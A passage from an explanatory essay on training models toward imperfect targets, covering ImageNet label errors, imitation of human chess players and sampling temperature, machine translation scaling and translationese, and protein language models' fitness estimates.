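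This result is weaker evidence about size than it looks. The suggested corrections came from a ResNet-50, so they may favour networks that resemble it. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries ranked 2nd and 28th, so details of training or image preparation matter at least as much as size. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, two of the weakest networks, stayed near the bottom. Northcutt and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but with only 18 photographs.

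### Better recognition or better guesses about labels

A year earlier, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked whether recent gains on ImageNet still reflected better recognition. They collected candidate labels from six models and kept the old label wherever all six agreed with it. Five people judged the candidates for each of the remaining 24,889 photographs. A photograph could now have several correct labels, and a classifier only had to name one of them.

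Among the weaker half of the classifiers tested, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old labels came with an extra 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. So recognition was still improving, but by much less than the old scores suggested. The two best single models agreed with the new labels about 90.5% of the time, compared with about 90.0% for the old labels.

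Part of the difference came from classifiers predicting which of several correct labels ImageNet would use. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that picking one of the correct labels at random would match the old label on 29.9% of the photographs in the "desktop computer" class. Two of the leading classifiers matched it on 71.1%. According to Volkov and colleagues, the search query that found a photograph usually determined its label, which often did not name the most prominent object. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the kind of photograph that each query returns.

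This labelling habit is harmless, since "desktop computer" is a correct answer. It resembles a writer's choice between "big" and "large". Learning it reduces the loss and raises the old score without improving recognition.

### What the newer labels show

Learning to repeat wrong labels is more serious. The best evidence on it comes from Volkov and colleagues (2026), who had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 test photographs from scratch. They found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong, a third of the photographs showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000 classes. The table gives four models' accuracy, measured against the new labels, on photographs that received only one.

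| Model | Training | Accuracy where the old label was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | web images with text | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | general chatbot | 80.9% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 scores 16 points higher than GPT-5.4 where the old label was right and more than 10 points lower where it was wrong. Hard photographs can't fully explain EVA-02's low accuracy in the last column, because it must have repeated at least a third of the wrong labels. Its published agreement with the old labels is 91.3% on the photographs with at least one valid class. Its correct answers on the properly labelled photographs are too few to account for that figure, even if every one of them matched the old label.

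*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measures this more directly, using a large set of public classifiers. On photographs outside its training set, the median classifier repeated about 47% of the wrong labels. If the wrong labels were random picks from the other 999 classes, a classifier could match only about one in a thousand. Many of ImageNet's errors are therefore systematic enough to predict from the picture, but others look random. In one group of 66 classifiers, 61% of the photographs where every classifier disagreed with the given label were mislabeled. By Guo's count, these mislabeled photographs account for about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

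The 47% figure is probably too high, because the new labels contain errors too. Guo compared two relabellings of ImageNet and found that they differed on whether the old label was right for 14% of the photographs. If the new label is wrong, a classifier that repeats the old label is correct. The annotators also saw suggestions from other models, which may have influenced them.

Label errors have only a modest effect on the choice between models. Guo also rescored the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, a test of pictures that an earlier model had failed to classify. Correcting the labels moved the ten best models by at most two places and raised the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point. That model gained credit for some answers that were wrong under the old labels, but lost credit for others that named objects not in the picture.

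### Where overfitting explains it equally well

A network can also repeat wrong labels because it has memorised its training examples. This is ordinary overfitting, and it happens with random errors as easily as with systematic ones. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks well past the point of best test accuracy, and the networks fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Removing the examples that looked mislabelled and retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 settings, by 11.6 points on average.

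A network that memorises its training labels has not reached the floor. If 80% of annotators call a certain kind of picture a cat, a network at the floor gives "cat" a probability of 80% for every picture of that kind. A network that memorises gives nearly 100% to whichever label each training picture has. Its loss is below the entropy of the labels on those pictures and above it on new ones. Stopping training earlier or adding data can bring its predictions closer to 80%, but neither removes an error that most annotators share.

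Testing on new pictures that have both old and corrected labels can separate the two explanations. Memorising should lower accuracy on both sets of labels, while learning the annotators' habits should raise it on the old labels and can lower it on the corrected ones. Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 network for 90, 270 and 900 passes through the training data. Between 90 and 270 passes, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 78.3% on the old labels and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% on the corrected ones. This is the pattern one would expect from learned habits, though changes this small could be chance. By 900 passes, accuracy had fallen to 77.1% on the old labels and 82.3% on the corrected ones, which is ordinary overfitting.

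Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that their reversed ranking could have several causes. The larger networks may have fitted errors in the training labels, or their designers may have tuned them on the same faulty test set. Tuning could explain a small advantage on the old labels, but it is less likely to explain Guo's result, because choosing between a few designs can't teach a network thousands of specific wrong labels.

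It is less certain whether large models learn such errors more readily than small ones, because the larger models often differ in their training too. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared 13 models on 625 classes, leaving out most of the animal species that non-experts find hard to tell apart. EVA-02 came first on the old labels but 12th on single-label photographs where the old label was wrong. InternVL3.5, a language model that accepts images, went from 11th to first, although its 38 billion parameters make it far larger than EVA-02.

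The same comparison included two versions of DINOv3, a model that learns from images without labels. One classified each photograph by finding the most similar ImageNet training photographs and using their labels. It was right on 27.1% of the photographs whose old label was wrong. The other, a smaller model that matched photographs to class names instead, was right on 36.0%. This suggests that exposure to ImageNet's labels matters more than size, although the two versions differ in other ways that could also affect the result.

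## Chess: learning from players who blunder

Trained annotators looked for the errors in ImageNet and made errors of their own. Chess moves can be judged much more reliably, because engines such as Stockfish have been stronger than any human for about 20 years and can estimate a player's chance of winning after every legal move. Researchers can therefore train a network on human games, mistakes included, and grade its moves separately with an engine.

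Most of this research uses games from Lichess, a free website that gives each player a rating. In 2020 the average rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. A blunder is usually defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

### Maia: imitation as the goal

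*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. Maia's design follows AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, but it trains on human games instead.

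The networks were most accurate on players rated close to those they had learned from, predicting 51% to 53% of moves. Stockfish predicted at most 41%, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, at most 46%. Weakening an engine does not make it err as people do. The version of Stockfish that searched furthest ahead predicted players of almost every rating, including weak ones, better than the shallower versions did. Maia predicted human moves better than Leela did, even when those moves were blunders. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, presumably because the search found things the players had missed. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports most of the human biases it looked for in Maia's moves, but not a reluctance to move pieces backwards.

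Maia is meant to be a realistic opponent or a tutor that can predict where learners go wrong. The goal is the distribution of human moves, which is also the training target, so KL(g‖p) is zero and any reduction in the loss is progress. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. This lowered the perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07, so the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 1.54 to 1.40 nats per move.

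*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, Maia-3. On a shared test set, the full model, with 79 million parameters, predicts 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Smaller versions with 5 million and 23 million parameters reach 55.4% and 56.6%. Nobody knows how much further the accuracy can rise. If only 60% of players choose the most popular move in some position, no predictor that sees just the position and the rating can be right more than 60% of the time there. As with text, more context helps. Maia-3 improved substantially when it also received the previous seven positions. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on thousands of one person's games adds 4 to 5 points to its accuracy for that person.

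A network that predicts a weak player's blunder may still represent what the player missed. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) examines positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating setting and the best move at a high one. Simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. Retraining only the last layer, which turns this activity into moves, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. This shows that many of the low-rated blunders come from the training target and not from missing knowledge. The method does not produce a generally strong player, because the positions were selected and a layer retrained for one concept usually did worse than the original on the others.

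### Playing above the rating cap

Maia imitates human players less closely when it plays than when it predicts their moves. In games it always chooses its most probable move, and *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, the announcement on Lichess, notes that each version plays above the level it learned from. The announcement compares Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia 1100's Lichess page has shown a rating of 1510 in rapid games.

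Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Transcendence*. The title is their term for a model outperforming every source of its training data. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters on Lichess games, capping player ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks learned from written lists of moves, with no picture of the board or information about ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

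The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1450 to 1500, but only when they nearly always played their most probable move. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap under any setting. The network capped at 1000 was rated more than 400 points above the best players in its training data.

### Sampling temperature and the majority vote

The setting that made the difference is the sampling temperature, a number T that controls how a model turns its predictions into choices. The network first computes a score z for each option. The program divides every score by T, takes the exponential of each result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

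P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

It then draws an option at random with these probabilities. At T = 1, they are the probabilities fitted to the data in training. Using any other temperature is equivalent to raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, for example, this amounts to squaring them, so an option that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. At T = 0.1, it becomes 1,024 times as likely. As T approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most probable option. Zhang and colleagues used 0.001 as their lowest temperature. Their networks write each move one character at a time, so the temperature acts on characters rather than whole moves, but the effect is similar.

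Suppose the training data come from three players who each face the same three positions. Anna blunders in the first, Ben in the second and Carla in the third, and otherwise they play the best move. In every position, two players choose the best move and one blunders, so a network at the floor gives the best move a probability of 2/3 and the blunder 1/3. At T = 1, it plays the best move 67% of the time, as often as each player does. Near T = 0, it always plays the more likely move and so makes no mistakes in these positions.

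Now suppose all three players play the first two positions correctly and make the same blunder in the third. Each still finds the best move in two positions out of three. But no player chooses the best move in the third position, so its probability is zero, and zero raised to any positive power is zero.

| Temperature | Best moves if the errors are in different positions | Loss on the players' moves in that case (nats) | Best moves if all share one error |
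|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.637 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.685 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.311 | 67% |
| near 0 | 100% | grows without limit | 67% |

The third column shows that the network predicts the players' moves less accurately when it plays better. Its loss is at the floor of 0.637 nats only at T = 1, where it plays no better than they do. All of the improvement comes from moving away from the learned distribution when choosing a move. Training towards the floor only gives the network an accurate estimate of how often the players choose each move.

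Zhang and colleagues proved the general form of this result. If every player contributes equally to every position, a network at the floor with T = 1 has an average score equal to the mean of the players' average scores, which can't exceed the best player's. At lower temperatures the network can outscore the best player, provided that always playing the most common move would. Image labels had a similar requirement, that the true class remain the most common label for each picture. If two of the three players shared a blunder, lowering the temperature would make the network worse in that position, because the chance of the blunder would rise from two in three toward certainty.

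Real players' errors are partly shared. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the position alone, whether more than 10% of the people who had faced it blundered. The network was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some positions are therefore recognisably more likely to lead to blunders, although people who blunder in the same position may still choose different bad moves.

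### What the lower temperature corrected

To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the network with the 1000 cap played against the easiest Stockfish level. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players usually play reasonably and lose through occasional blunders, which a vote can remove.

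After about the sixteenth move, most positions occur only once in the training data until the endgame. With only one recorded move to count, the network can't take a literal vote and has to combine evidence from similar positions. A low temperature can also remove errors that come from the network rather than the players. For example, the networks could write illegal moves, and they lost the game if five attempts produced no legal one. Some of the gain may come from avoiding such errors, which are part of the reducible loss.

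It is unclear why the effect vanished at 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games were not diverse enough. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. They found that the entropy of players' moves in common positions fell as the rating cap rose, but this is weak support because the entropy also includes harmless choices between good moves. The network may also have been the limit. Two networks trained on games with rating caps 300 points apart ended at nearly the same level, which would be expected if a small model that isn't given the board position could not get far beyond 1500. Training the same network on stronger players would help distinguish between these explanations.

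### Other ways to surpass the sources

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the voting result with invented facts, which let them control who was wrong about what. In one experiment, 100 simulated writers each knew about 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the writers'.

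They also identified a case in which copying the data is enough to beat the players who produced it. Suppose that one chess player always finds the best move in openings and never in endgames, and another does the reverse. Each is right half the time over the two phases. If 90% of the recorded openings come from the first player and 90% of the endgames from the second, a network at the floor plays the best move 90% of the time at T = 1. It beats both players because the training target is better than either, but it can't beat the target without some other change. Abreu and colleagues found a corresponding effect with their invented facts. Even when non-experts shared misconceptions, models became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

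A third route is to combine knowledge that no single writer has in full. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required one fact from each of two specialists. A billion-parameter model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. Writing out the intermediate step raised the model's accuracy to over 60%. The gain comes from generalising to questions outside the training data, where the floor on training loss does not apply.

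Other methods don't give every demonstrator an equal vote, or they go beyond the recorded behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates how skilled each demonstrator is. In one test, six demonstrators chose the best action only about 10% of the time on average, but the algorithm still outperformed every rival method that lacked privileged information. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with exploration. On the Atari game BeamRider, the method scored several times as much as its demonstrator, even when random actions replaced up to half of the demonstrated ones.

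### Replacing the human moves

A more direct remedy is to change what the network learns to predict. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind took the positions from 10 million Lichess games but discarded the players' moves. They ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained their largest network, with 270 million parameters, to predict these estimates. It evaluates every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching ahead.

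This network reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 against humans. Against other programs it was rated only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations reached 2713. The two pools of opponents may not be comparable, and the network had some help in finishing won games. Even so, it played far better than networks that copy ordinary players, even though the positions in both cases came from human games. Evaluations were also more useful than the engine's choices alone. With the same number of training examples, a small network that copied only Stockfish's best move was rated about 250 points lower than one that learned the value of each move.

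Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained on an engine's labels is unlikely to greatly outperform that engine. They also gave every forced checkmate the same value, a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. The network could therefore switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and it sometimes drew or lost. They corrected this by consulting Stockfish when all of the top five moves looked almost certain to win.

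Improving the labels further made little difference to a small network. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move changed the network's accuracy on chess puzzles from 84.0% to 83.3%. The network's predictions were probably too far from the labels for small errors in the labels to matter. Fitting the existing labels more closely was more useful than correcting them, whereas a network that already predicts human blunders accurately would gain more from better labels.

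Leela Chess Zero learns from a target that keeps improving instead of from a fixed teacher. It plays against itself and uses search to find better moves than its network would choose alone. The network then learns to predict the results of the search, which makes the next round of search stronger. Monroe and colleagues trained a network on games from this process, using the same basic design as Maia-3. With that network, Leela gained over 100 rating points and won several computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

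## Machine translation: lower loss without better translations

No program can judge a translation as reliably as a chess engine judges a move. A sentence also has many good translations, so even a model trained only on flawless ones would have a loss well above zero. Training teaches the model to match the distribution of translations found on the web for a given sentence, while the goal is a translation that is accurate and reads naturally. Researchers measure how close a model comes to that goal with automatic scores or by asking professional translators.

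*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2021), an early study from Google, measured the floor, the loss and the quality of the output on the same models. The researchers trained 95 models to translate between English and German, in both directions, on about 2.2 billion sentence pairs from the web. Each model had an encoder, which reads the original, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. The researchers varied the depth of one or both parts, so that each part had between roughly 40 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters.

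### Translated text and natural text

Translated sentences tend to be simpler, more uniform and more literal than sentences originally written in the language, a style known as translationese. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, give the example of a German phrase that a language model translated as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life". Translationese also has a smaller vocabulary. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that Chinese translated from English uses a less varied vocabulary than original Chinese.

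There are therefore two kinds of test set. A source-original set for English to German starts with sentences by English writers, which translators put into German, so the model has to predict translationese. A target-original set starts with sentences by German writers, which translators put into English. The model receives the translated English and has to predict the natural German.

Most users of translation programs give them text originally written in the source language, so source-original test sets are closer to normal use. WMT, an annual translation competition, adopted them as its standard in 2019.

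### A separate floor for each test set

Ghorbani and colleagues modeled the loss as a constant floor plus a term that shrinks as the encoder or decoder grows, with a separate exponent for each. In the enlarged 2022 version of the study, this formula explained 99.4% of the variation in loss on one source-original test set, while a formula based on the total number of parameters explained only 78.8%. Every test set had its own exponents and floor.

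The baseline model had six layers each in its encoder and decoder and about 280 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. According to the fits, a model 2.5 times as large would have a reducible loss below 0.05 nats on every source-original set. The target-original sets would require a model about 11 times as large, with some 3 billion parameters. At a reducible loss of 0.05 nats, a model gives the tokens of the reference translation, on a geometric average, about 95% of the probability they would have at the floor. Translationese seems to need less capacity because it is less varied.

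These floors include more than the entropy of professional translation. The models learned from web text, and the references came from hired translators, so each constant also contains the divergence between the two, as it did when Henighan and colleagues tested photograph models on ImageNet. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards a mixture of 90% the recorded token and 10% an even spread over the whole vocabulary, may have raised the floors further. A model that fits this mixture perfectly still has up to −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, of avoidable loss, which is twice the 0.05 threshold. A reducible loss near zero therefore means only that a bigger model, trained in the same way, would hardly predict the translators' words any better.

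### Where the scores stopped rising

Ghorbani and colleagues scored the translations with two metrics, BLEU and BLEURT. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of a translation's words and sequences of up to four words also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings. It also compares the output with a reference, but it can score a translation highly even when the wording differs.

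On the target-original sets, both scores rose as the loss fell. For the better models, BLEU followed a power law in the loss, so cutting the loss by a given percentage raised BLEU by a fixed percentage.

On the source-original sets, larger models again had lower losses, but beyond a certain point their BLEU scores fell. The largest models scored below medium-sized ones throughout training, so training for too long can't be the explanation. BLEURT showed the same pattern. (Protein models show a comparable decline, described in the next section.)

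Even on the target-original sets, loss did not fully predict translation quality. At the same loss, models with an enlarged encoder produced better-scoring translations than models with an enlarged decoder. But enlarging the decoder reduced the loss faster, so a developer who looked only at the loss would tend to give the decoder too many parameters.

In *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021) found that loss and BLEU improved together in small models, with at most 56 million parameters, and they used the loss to predict BLEU. The two studies are compatible if lower loss brings better translations while a model is still learning the languages, but not when it is near the floor.

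### Whether the scores misjudged the larger models

Ghorbani and colleagues did not ask people to rate the translations, so the larger models may have translated better than their scores indicate. The references in a source-original set are translationese. If a larger model writes more natural German than the translators did, the difference lowers its BLEU score. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) describes models that can be switched between translationese and natural text, and reports the highest BLEU when the chosen style matches that of the references.

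In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of an improvement that BLEU scores did not reflect. Back-translation creates extra training data by machine-translating natural text from the target language into the source language. The new model then learns to produce the natural text from its translation. Edunov and colleagues compared models trained with and without such data. Professional translators rated the output against the original sentence, without seeing a reference translation. The table shows the results on source-original sentences, with ratings in standard deviations from each rater's average.

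| Direction | BLEU without back-translation | BLEU with it | Human rating without it | Human rating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The translators preferred the models with back-translation in all four directions, although BLEU fell in three of them. Edunov and colleagues attribute the preference to more fluent output.

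The same thing could have happened to the larger models of Ghorbani and colleagues, but it would not fully explain their result. They measured the loss on the same references as BLEU, and the larger models gave those references a higher probability, so there must be another reason why BLEU did not improve with the loss. One possible reason is the step in which the program chooses a translation, because BLEU scores only that translation, while the loss depends on the probability of the reference.

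#### The most probable translation

Ghorbani and colleagues chose translations by beam search, which builds several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable ones (here, four) at each step. They tuned the search settings for the baseline model and used the same settings for all the others. Those settings could have suited the larger models poorly and made their translations worse, but the larger models still improved on the target-original sets.

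The most probable translation may not be a good one. In chess, always playing the most probable move removed blunders because they differed from player to player. But translators share a habit of literal wording, so choosing the most probable wording can reinforce it. Good translations may also split their probability among many phrasings, while a literal translation has few.

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, cite a German sentence saying that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search produced "with announcement". Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", but the model assigned both of their sentences a far lower probability than the beam search output.

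They then tried a different way of choosing each sentence's translation. They drew 1,000 random translations from the model and picked the one most similar to the rest on average, as measured by BLEURT. Professional translators marked the errors, counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. The table shows the average scores for English to German.

| Translation | Log-probability under the model | BLEU | Error points per sentence |
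|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −11.5 | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| Most similar to the other samples | −18.7 | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| Human translator | −38.0 | 31.5 | 0.39 |

Less probable translations had fewer errors. The new method had a much smaller advantage from German to English, where the human translation came last because it contained serious errors.

This experiment compares translations by one model, not models with different losses, but Freitag and colleagues also repeated it with a model a quarter of the size. The new method raised the translators' rating from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale from 0 to 6 with the larger model, but lowered it from 4.31 to 3.55 with the smaller one. The method relies on the model's samples being a fair substitute for human translations, so a closer match to the training data did help when the search used it. The larger model was only about the size of the baseline in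 the Google scaling study, so the comparison does not cover the sizes at which the scores fell.

#### Later evidence

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, found another case where loss fell but translations did not reliably improve. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text, then on translation. When the web text was half English and half French, training on more of it improved both the loss and the scores for English to French. When the web text was all English, training on more of it still reduced the loss on translations, but BLEU and COMET, a learned score similar to BLEURT, fluctuated or fell. This mismatch between loss and scores occurred only when the model had relatively little translation data in the second stage.

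Human judgements of larger models are mixed. Li and colleagues had three expert translators mark the translationese in the output of several language models. From English to Chinese, GPT-4's translations contained less of it than GPT-3.5's, and the 13-billion-parameter version of a specialised model produced less than the 7-billion version. From German to English, the models hardly differed.

Ghorbani and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence that, on the kind of text that matters most to users, a falling loss can stop predicting the standard scores, but much weaker evidence that the translations got worse.

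### Training on another model's translations

Ghorbani and colleagues also replaced the training data with machine-made pairs. They collected German web pages, translated them into English with a 380-million-parameter model, and trained new models to translate the English back into the original German. Larger models had lower losses on these pairs, but on the test sets the loss stopped falling at about 400 million parameters and then rose.

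Ghorbani and colleagues hypothesize that the threshold reflects the capacity of the translator that wrote the English. Larger models might then be learning quirks of the translator's English that human writers do not share. The researchers tried only one size of translator, so the closeness of 380 and 400 million could be a coincidence, and they left the hypothesis for others to check.

In another experiment, a machine translation system generated the German text that the models had to predict. Even the smallest models reached a loss of about 0.16 nats, compared with roughly 0.9 for ordinary models on web test sets. A system that always outputs its single best guess is perfectly predictable whether or not the guess is correct, so the low loss is not evidence of good translation.

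In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) used four translation models of different sizes to translate the same German text into English, then trained a model of fixed size on each version. When data was the limiting factor, the loss fell in proportion to about D^−0.28 with human translations, where D is the amount of data, but only about D^−0.19 with machine translations. Ten times as much data therefore cut the loss to about 65% of its previous value with machine translations, compared with 52% with human ones. Random noise, such as deleted words, raised the loss that the models eventually reached but left the exponent almost unchanged. This fits the distinction between scattered and systematic errors, since a translation model repeats its mistakes on similar sentences.

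The larger translators did not improve the exponent, but the fitted constants imply that they lowered the loss reached with unlimited data, from about 1.35 nats with the smallest translator to 1.17 with the largest. The quality of the translator therefore limits the model that learns from it. Bansal and colleagues kept the size of that model fixed, so their experiment can't show whether the 400-million threshold would change with the size of the translator.

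#### When machine-made text helps

Human-made training data has faults, and a good translator can remove some of them. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained small "student" models on the translations of a larger "teacher" model. The students were generally worse than the teacher but better than models of the same size trained on the original data. On sentences whose original translations were poor, the students scored higher than the teacher on an automatic estimate of quality. They also inherited some of the teacher's faults. For example, they got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often, on average, than the models trained on the original data.

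Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) obtained a larger gain in *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*. They had PaLM-2, a Google language model, write 512 translations of each passage and kept the one that an automatic quality metric rated highest. A model trained from scratch on fewer than a million of these passages scored 80.62 on COMET for English to German. The same model trained on a web collection with 300 times as many examples scored 78.79. Part of the gain came from the length of the passages, since the test used whole paragraphs and most of the web examples were single sentences. PaLM-2 also improved when it was trained further on its own selected translations. Selection makes this possible by giving the model a better training target than its ordinary output.

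Developers can correct the style of the target in a similar way. Li and colleagues examined 1,000 examples from a collection used to train language models for translation, and found substantial translationese in 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones. Asking GPT-4 to translate in a natural style did not help. Asking it to polish a translation it had already made cut the share of documents with substantial translationese from 43% to 25%, so it could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate. Li and colleagues also used language models to polish the reference translations and trained two smaller models on the results. Both learned to translate more naturally, as rated by people and by automatic measures.

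## Protein sequences: better prediction, worse estimates of function

Mutated proteins have an advantage over translations as a test case, because a laboratory can measure how well they work. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A protein language model learns to predict these amino acids much as other language models predict words. It is trained on natural sequences, which biologists have read from living organisms and stored in public databases.

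Many researchers want these models to estimate fitness, meaning how well a protein would work if some of its amino acids changed. Such estimates could help doctors judge whether a patient's mutation is likely to cause disease and help engineers choose which changes to make to an enzyme. But the models are trained to match the distribution of natural sequences, while these researchers want a distribution that gives better-working proteins a higher probability.

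### From probabilities to fitness

The usual estimate compares the probabilities that a model q gives to the mutated protein and to the natural one, called the wild type:

score = ln q(mutant) − ln q(wild type)

The reasoning is that evolution removes damaging mutations, so they should be rare in natural sequences. A score near zero predicts a harmless mutation, and a strongly negative score predicts a damaging one. Some models, such as Meta's ESM2, learn by filling in hidden amino acids. To score a mutation with one of these models, researchers usually hide the mutated position and compare the probabilities the model gives to the natural and mutant amino acids. If the natural one gets 60% and the mutant 3%, the score is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0. This estimate is called zero-shot because the model was not trained on fitness measurements.

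Researchers check the estimates with deep mutational scans. They make thousands of variants of one protein, select for the ones that work, for example by growing cells that need the protein, and count how common each variant becomes. They then compare the model's ranking of the variants with the measured ranking. A Spearman rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. ProteinGym, the standard collection, contains more than 200 of these scans.

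### Ancestry in the data

In *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (2022), Weinstein, Amin and colleagues argue that a perfect model of natural sequences would estimate fitness badly. They distinguish two distributions. The first, p0, is the one that natural sequences actually follow, which is the training target. The second, p∞, is the one that evolution would produce if every sequence had evolved independently for an unlimited time. Under standard models of population genetics,

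p∞(x) = exp(β·f(x)) / Z

where f(x) is the logarithm of the fitness of sequence x, β is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If natural sequences followed p∞, the more probable of two sequences would always be the fitter one, and a model at the floor would rank mutants perfectly.

But natural sequences have not evolved independently. Two sequences may be alike because the alternatives don't work, or because they share a recent common ancestor. Databases also cover some species far more thoroughly than others. In a study that Valence Labs summarises in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling across the tree of life*, species explained 26% to 69% of the variation in likelihood among proteins of the same type, depending on the model.

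Weinstein and colleagues give the example of two harmless mutations at different positions. The second arose in a lineage that already had the first, so no natural sequence has the second alone. Suppose half of the natural sequences have neither mutation, a quarter have only the first and a quarter have both. The table compares a model at the floor with a site-by-site model, which learns how often each position has mutated but treats the positions as independent.

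| Mutations present | Model at the floor (p0) | Site-by-site model | Fitness alone (p∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| First only | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Second only | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

The model at the floor treats the last sequence as impossible, although it would work as well as the others. The site-by-site model predicts natural sequences less accurately, with a loss 0.216 nats above the floor. Yet its KL divergence to p∞ is only 0.131 nats, compared with 0.347 for the model at the floor. The difference is again 0.216 nats, so everything the simple model loses in prediction, it gains in closeness to fitness. (In the opposite order, the leftover term KL(g‖p) is infinite, because p0 gives a working sequence zero probability.)

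The trade-off is this favourable only because the simple model's assumption is true. If the second mutation were fatal without the first, the same natural sequences could have arisen, but the zero would be right and the site-by-site model wrong.

### Why more sequences cannot settle it

Weinstein and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general. They assume only that the order of the sequences in a database carries no information. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite collection of this kind looks exactly like independent draws from some distribution p0. The alternative fitness function ln p0(x)/β then explains every sequence without any shared ancestry, and it fits the data as well as the true fitness and family tree, whatever those are. With more sequences we can estimate p0 more precisely, but we still cannot tell how much of it is due to fitness.

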